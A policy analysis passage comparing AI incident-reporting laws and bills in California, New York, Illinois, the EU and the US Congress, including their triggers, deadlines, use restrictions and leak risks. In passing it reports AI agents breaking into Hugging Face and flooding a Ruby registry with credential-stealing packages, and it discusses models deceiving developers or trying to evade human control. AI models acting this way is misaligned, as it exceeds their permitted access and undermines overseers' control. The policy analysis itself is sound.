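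## Laws and bills that require AI developers to report

Governments have begun to pass laws that require AI developers to report, but most of these laws cover incidents, not dangerous capability findings. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US duty to disclose alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A publicly traded company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. Neither rule would usually cover a worrying test result that a developer keeps to itself. In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic and other developers pledged to work with outside evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

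California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, though the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty is uncertain.

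Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, in June, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection | Maximum fine |
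|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Incidents, mostly after injury; summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger; summaries normally quarterly | State emergency office | Public-records exemption | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | Confidentiality; reporting admits no wrongdoing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
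| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Incidents, near misses and capabilities | 7 days, or sooner for imminent danger | Commerce Department | Public-records exemption and use restriction | $2 million per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger; summaries normally quarterly | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Need-to-know handling | $1 million per day |

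### What California learns

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, and SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

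The gap comes from the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". The Institute for Law & AI points out that stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only on a catastrophic scale, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is very hard to judge.

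The report on a qualifying incident can be brief. The law's reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the company to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description, and to state whether it was using the model internally. The report goes to Cal OES, the governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't let Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

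SB 53 comes closer to covering dangerous capability findings through the confidential summaries that large developers send Cal OES, normally every three months. These summaries describe any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. But if the developer of the hypothetical weapon-capable model has tested it and not released it, the developer could honestly rate this risk as low, since its employees are unlikely to build a weapon, and barely mention the finding.

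Even a frank summary might not reach anyone who could prepare a defence. The law lets state officials send incident reports to the federal government but gives them no such authority for internal-risk summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. These limits protect against information hazards, but an emergency office in California could know of a weapon-related ability that federal biodefence officials did not know about.

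The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies may treat the summaries as a formality, since they must file them even when nothing has changed, and that the result could be "bureaucratic sludge" that buries real risks. But one advantage of a fixed schedule is that filing a summary doesn't tell outsiders that anything has gone wrong.

Employees may be a better source of reports than developers. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the law forbids contracts that stop certain employees from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees could therefore report a finding that the company had no duty to report. The law also bans retaliation against them but doesn't offer them a reward.

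The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by a group that Scott Singer led, defends the thinking behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check, and that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The critics seem right about reports, because Cal OES can't investigate what a company leaves out. California has since passed laws that set up independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, which could fill part of this gap.

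It is too early to judge how much reporting SB 53 has led to. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports, but the office appears not to have published a count. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill follow California's model but set shorter reporting deadlines. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* gives the same deadline for the Illinois bill, or 24 hours if there is a possible imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only New York exempts accredited colleges doing academic research,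 according to the table in KPMG (2026).

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could uncover a dangerous finding that the company had not reported. But the audits don't begin until 2028, a year after the duty to report to the state takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

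### How far the EU's duty reaches

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which suggests that the EU's reporting duty is broader than California's, but the Institute for Law & AI is less sure. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged none.

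The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. Neither document binds the courts. In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a software registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report it, and the Institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why.

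The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Institute argues that the Act probably covered the incident because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part. A similar break-in by internal models alone might go unreported.

A dangerous capability finding is not a serious incident under the Act's definition. However, the code of practice expects signatories to report how their models performed in evaluations, including adversarial tests. No regime now in force comes closer to requiring companies to report capabilities, but signing is voluntary, and it is unclear how far the code covers models that companies do not release. The Institute would extend incident reporting to any material increase in the risk from biological weapons and similar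 dangers, whether or not harm had occurred.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets, but lets them exchange some of it with American counterparts. The code adds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That protection is much weaker than a use restriction, because the Commission could still use the facts in a report to build a case. The Institute suggests that the Commission could treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith, or go further and offer a safe harbour like the one in aviation.

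### A bill that covers capabilities

H.R. 9477 would require a developer to report a model that could materially help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or that could help people acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons they could not otherwise make. The hypothetical weapon finding fits this description almost exactly. Developers would also have to report theft of a model's weights, attempts by a model to evade human control, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. The Commerce Secretary could add other dangers by regulation.

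A developer would not have to report a model's attempt to evade control if testers deliberately provoked it, customers were not using the model, and the attempt did not suggest similar behaviour after release. This exception does not cover weapon or hacking abilities, which is sensible because companies normally find those abilities by testing for them.

The bill is less clear about AI that speeds up AI research. A developer would have to report this ability only when a model had shown it "unprompted". Researchers almost always give a model a task, so a company could argue that its model never showed the ability unprompted. Anthropic might have made this argument about the acceleration that METR measured in 2026. If Congress wants to hear about such findings, it should delete or define "unprompted".

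The duty would begin when a company "knows, or reasonably believes" that it has something to report. The bill doesn't require testing, so a company could run fewer tests to avoid finding anything it would have to report. Aviation's deadline, by contrast, can also start when a person should have known of a violation.

The bill would apply only to models and developers that the Commerce Secretary designates. In setting the thresholds, the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model has the dangerous abilities in question. But the Secretary may have no way of knowing what an unreleased model can do before its developer reports. The bill allows a threshold based on something easier to observe, such as the computing power used in training, which would avoid this problem.

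### What a report could still lead to

A report under H.R. 9477 could not serve as evidence against the developer that submitted it in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings, and people suing the developer could not demand a copy. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill also exempts reports from public-records laws, and submitting one would not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

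These protections resemble those in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but H.R. 9477 lacks that law's exceptions for rule-making and for certain crimes. A regulator that learned from several reports that a type of model was dangerous might therefore have to ignore those reports when writing rules for the companies that sent them.

However, the bill lets agencies use reports to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Suppose the developer reports the weapon finding and the Commerce Department orders it not to release the model. H.R. 9477 would give the department no new power to block a release, so the order would need to be based on another law, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026. Such an order would both regulate the developer and prevent a risk.

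When the two rules conflict, the power to prevent a risk takes priority, because the bill states that nothing in the use restriction limits that power. The ban on regulating the developer therefore has to be read more narrowly. A sensible reading would let Commerce hold back the dangerous model but not fine the company for breaking its own safety framework. The bill doesn't draw this line clearly, and officials could describe almost any restriction on a dangerous model as prevention. A developer could sue, but a judge might be reluctant to overrule an agency on national security.

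In the reporting condition given earlier, the bill would therefore lower E, the expected legal cost of a report, but do little to reduce D, the cost of delay. It would help a company that mainly feared losing a launch much less than one that mainly feared lawsuits.

State officials would have less freedom than federal ones to act on a report made under H.R. 9477. The bill defines an "agency" as a federal body, so the power to use a report to prevent a risk would not extend to the states. The 15 attorneys general who told OpenAI to stop certain hacking tests could not have relied on such a report, even if they had received a copy. They could still have acted on the company's public posts, because the bill preserves liability based on information obtained independently of the report.

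A developer's original test logs would also remain available to investigators and people suing the developer, because the bill protects supporting material only if the company created it for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting a report. This limit stops a company from shielding old emails by attaching them to a report, but it also gives the company a reason to keep its ordinary records bland and write frank analysis only for the government.

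The bar on using a report as evidence protects only the developer that submitted it. A prosecutor could apparently use the same report against an executive or an outside evaluator. Someone who feared personal liability might write a vaguer report or advise the company to conclude that it had nothing to report. US cartel leniency deals with a similar problem by protecting employees who cooperate.

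### Ten members of Congress

The Commerce Secretary would have to tell ten members of Congress about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the report involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The ten are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees.

Telling legislators is useful because someone outside the administration would then know if Commerce received an alarming report and did nothing. The two minority leaders matter most, because the other eight legislators might all belong to the president's party.

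The risk to secrecy depends on how much the Secretary tells them. The bill requires the Secretary to "inform" them of a report but not to send the report itself, so a short notice might be enough. Such a notice would withhold the dangerous details but still reveal that a particular company had a model with a particular ability, which creates an idea hazard. At the 1% risk per recipient used in earlier examples, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%, and their staff would increase it further.

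The bill's protections would still apply when a report goes to other federal agencies, but the bill doesn't expressly extend them to reports sent to Congress. The Constitution protects members from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debate, so only the Senate could punish a senator who read the notice aloud during one. However, presidents already tell a group of eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations. Sharing a short warning with ten people seems acceptable, but the details of a weapon finding should go only to people who need them.

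### Reports under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would have covered the Hugging Face break-in because it counts loss of control as an incident even when nobody is hurt. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

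The 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to dangerous capability findings. Large developers would instead send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Like California's summaries, these could leave out a dangerous capability, since a model that can help build weapons may pose little risk while only employees use it.

The government would receive findings more reliably at release, because a developer launching a new model would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer could redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but would have to justify the redactions and send Commerce the full version. If it first offered the model confidentially for security reasons, it could delay publication and send the report only to Commerce. This option would suit a programme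 like Project Glasswing, although Anthropic announced that model publicly.

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. The organisation would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would have to tell Commerce within seven days of concluding that a model's new abilities had made the developer's safeguards inadequate. This raises q, the chance of exposure, because someone outside the company could reveal what the company had not. But a weapon-capable model that the company kept securely locked away might not trigger this duty, because its safeguards could still be adequate.

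The bill protects these organisations much better than it protects developers. A licensed organisation would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Its assessments would also be exempt from public-records requests. The developer's incident reports and quarterly summaries would not be exempt, though existing law may protect the trade secrets in them. The bill does not bar anyone from using those reports as evidence or as grounds for regulating the company.

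Commerce would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but also send copies to any state attorney general who opted in. Those attorneys general could sue developers for breaking the bill's reporting and transparency rules, so a company's reports would reach the officials most likely to use them against it. If all 50 opted in and each had the same 1% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%.

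The bill would also reassure developers by limiting the federal government's power to restrict models over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The first order would last at most 45 days. A longer order would need written findings that the developer could challenge in court. No other federal action to restrict a model on these grounds would be enforceable.

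A company that feared a sudden shutdown might value this more than a promise not to use its report in court, because it would know who could act, on what grounds and for how long. But the limits cover only actions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could still restrict a model by claiming a less serious danger. The bill might have blocked the June 2026 export-control order, depending on the government's reasons for the order, which are not fully public.

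### Federal rules or state ones

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for AI developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the sponsor's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the bill would override. The post warns that the bill has no clause linking the ban on state rules to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal duties, the ban might survive and leave no reporting rules.

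SB 53 contains a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. Cal OES may designate a federal standard at least as strict as California's, and a company that meets that standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. If the federal standard disappears or becomes too weak, the state must withdraw the designation.

California is preparing to ask more of AI developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of development and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new laws (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety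 rules*). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers.

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed amendments that would extend SB 53's reporting requirements to capability findings. Large developers would report every quarter on each type of catastrophic risk, including any conclusion that a model had reached or was likely to reach a dangerous capability. They would have 24 hours to warn Cal OES if a risk rose well above the level last reported. The state could share these reports with the federal government and send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness.

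These amendments would get a finding to more of the people who need it. But a developer would be sending it to a state that might soon have the power to shut down its model, and SB 53's reporting section doesn't restrict how reports can be used. Independent testing would make hiding a finding riskier, which may be enough to offset this disincentive to report.

### Does protection let companies off?

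If the law already requires a report, it isn't obvious why a company should get legal protection for sending one, since people don't usually get immunity for obeying the law. Supporters of protection can reply that a duty to report dangerous findings is unusually easy to evade, because the company decides what it "reasonably believes" and outsiders rarely see its tests.

In the earlier example, reporting cost the company 30 without a use restriction and 18 with one. Suppose the chance of exposure is only 5%, and exposure costs the company 100 before any fine, so staying silent costs 5 on average. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the fine would have to exceed 500 without a use restriction, but only 260 with one. Protection and penalties therefore work better together, and H.R. 9477 has both. Its fines could reach $200 million for 100 days of concealment, and Commerce could subpoena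 records to find out what a company had hidden.

The strongest objection comes from people a model might harm. If someone used the weapon-capable model in an attack a year after its developer reported the finding, the victims' families would want to prove that the company had known of the danger. The dated report would be the best evidence, and H.R. 9477 would keep it out of court. The families could still seek the original test logs, but those might be much less explicit about the danger.

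The public would also learn very little. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act provide for annual incident summaries that omit company names, but H.R. 9477 doesn't even require a published count of reports. Watchdog groups could not check a finding against a company's promises the way the Midas Project did with OpenAI. Journalists and voters would have to rely on ten politicians to notice if the system was failing.

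Barring the report as evidence seems justified even though it disadvantages victims, because without that protection the developer might not report at all, and defenders would get no warning. The ban on using reports to regulate is harder to justify, because regulators need to know what the most capable models can do in order to write good rules. Congress could copy the 2015 Act's exception for rule-making.
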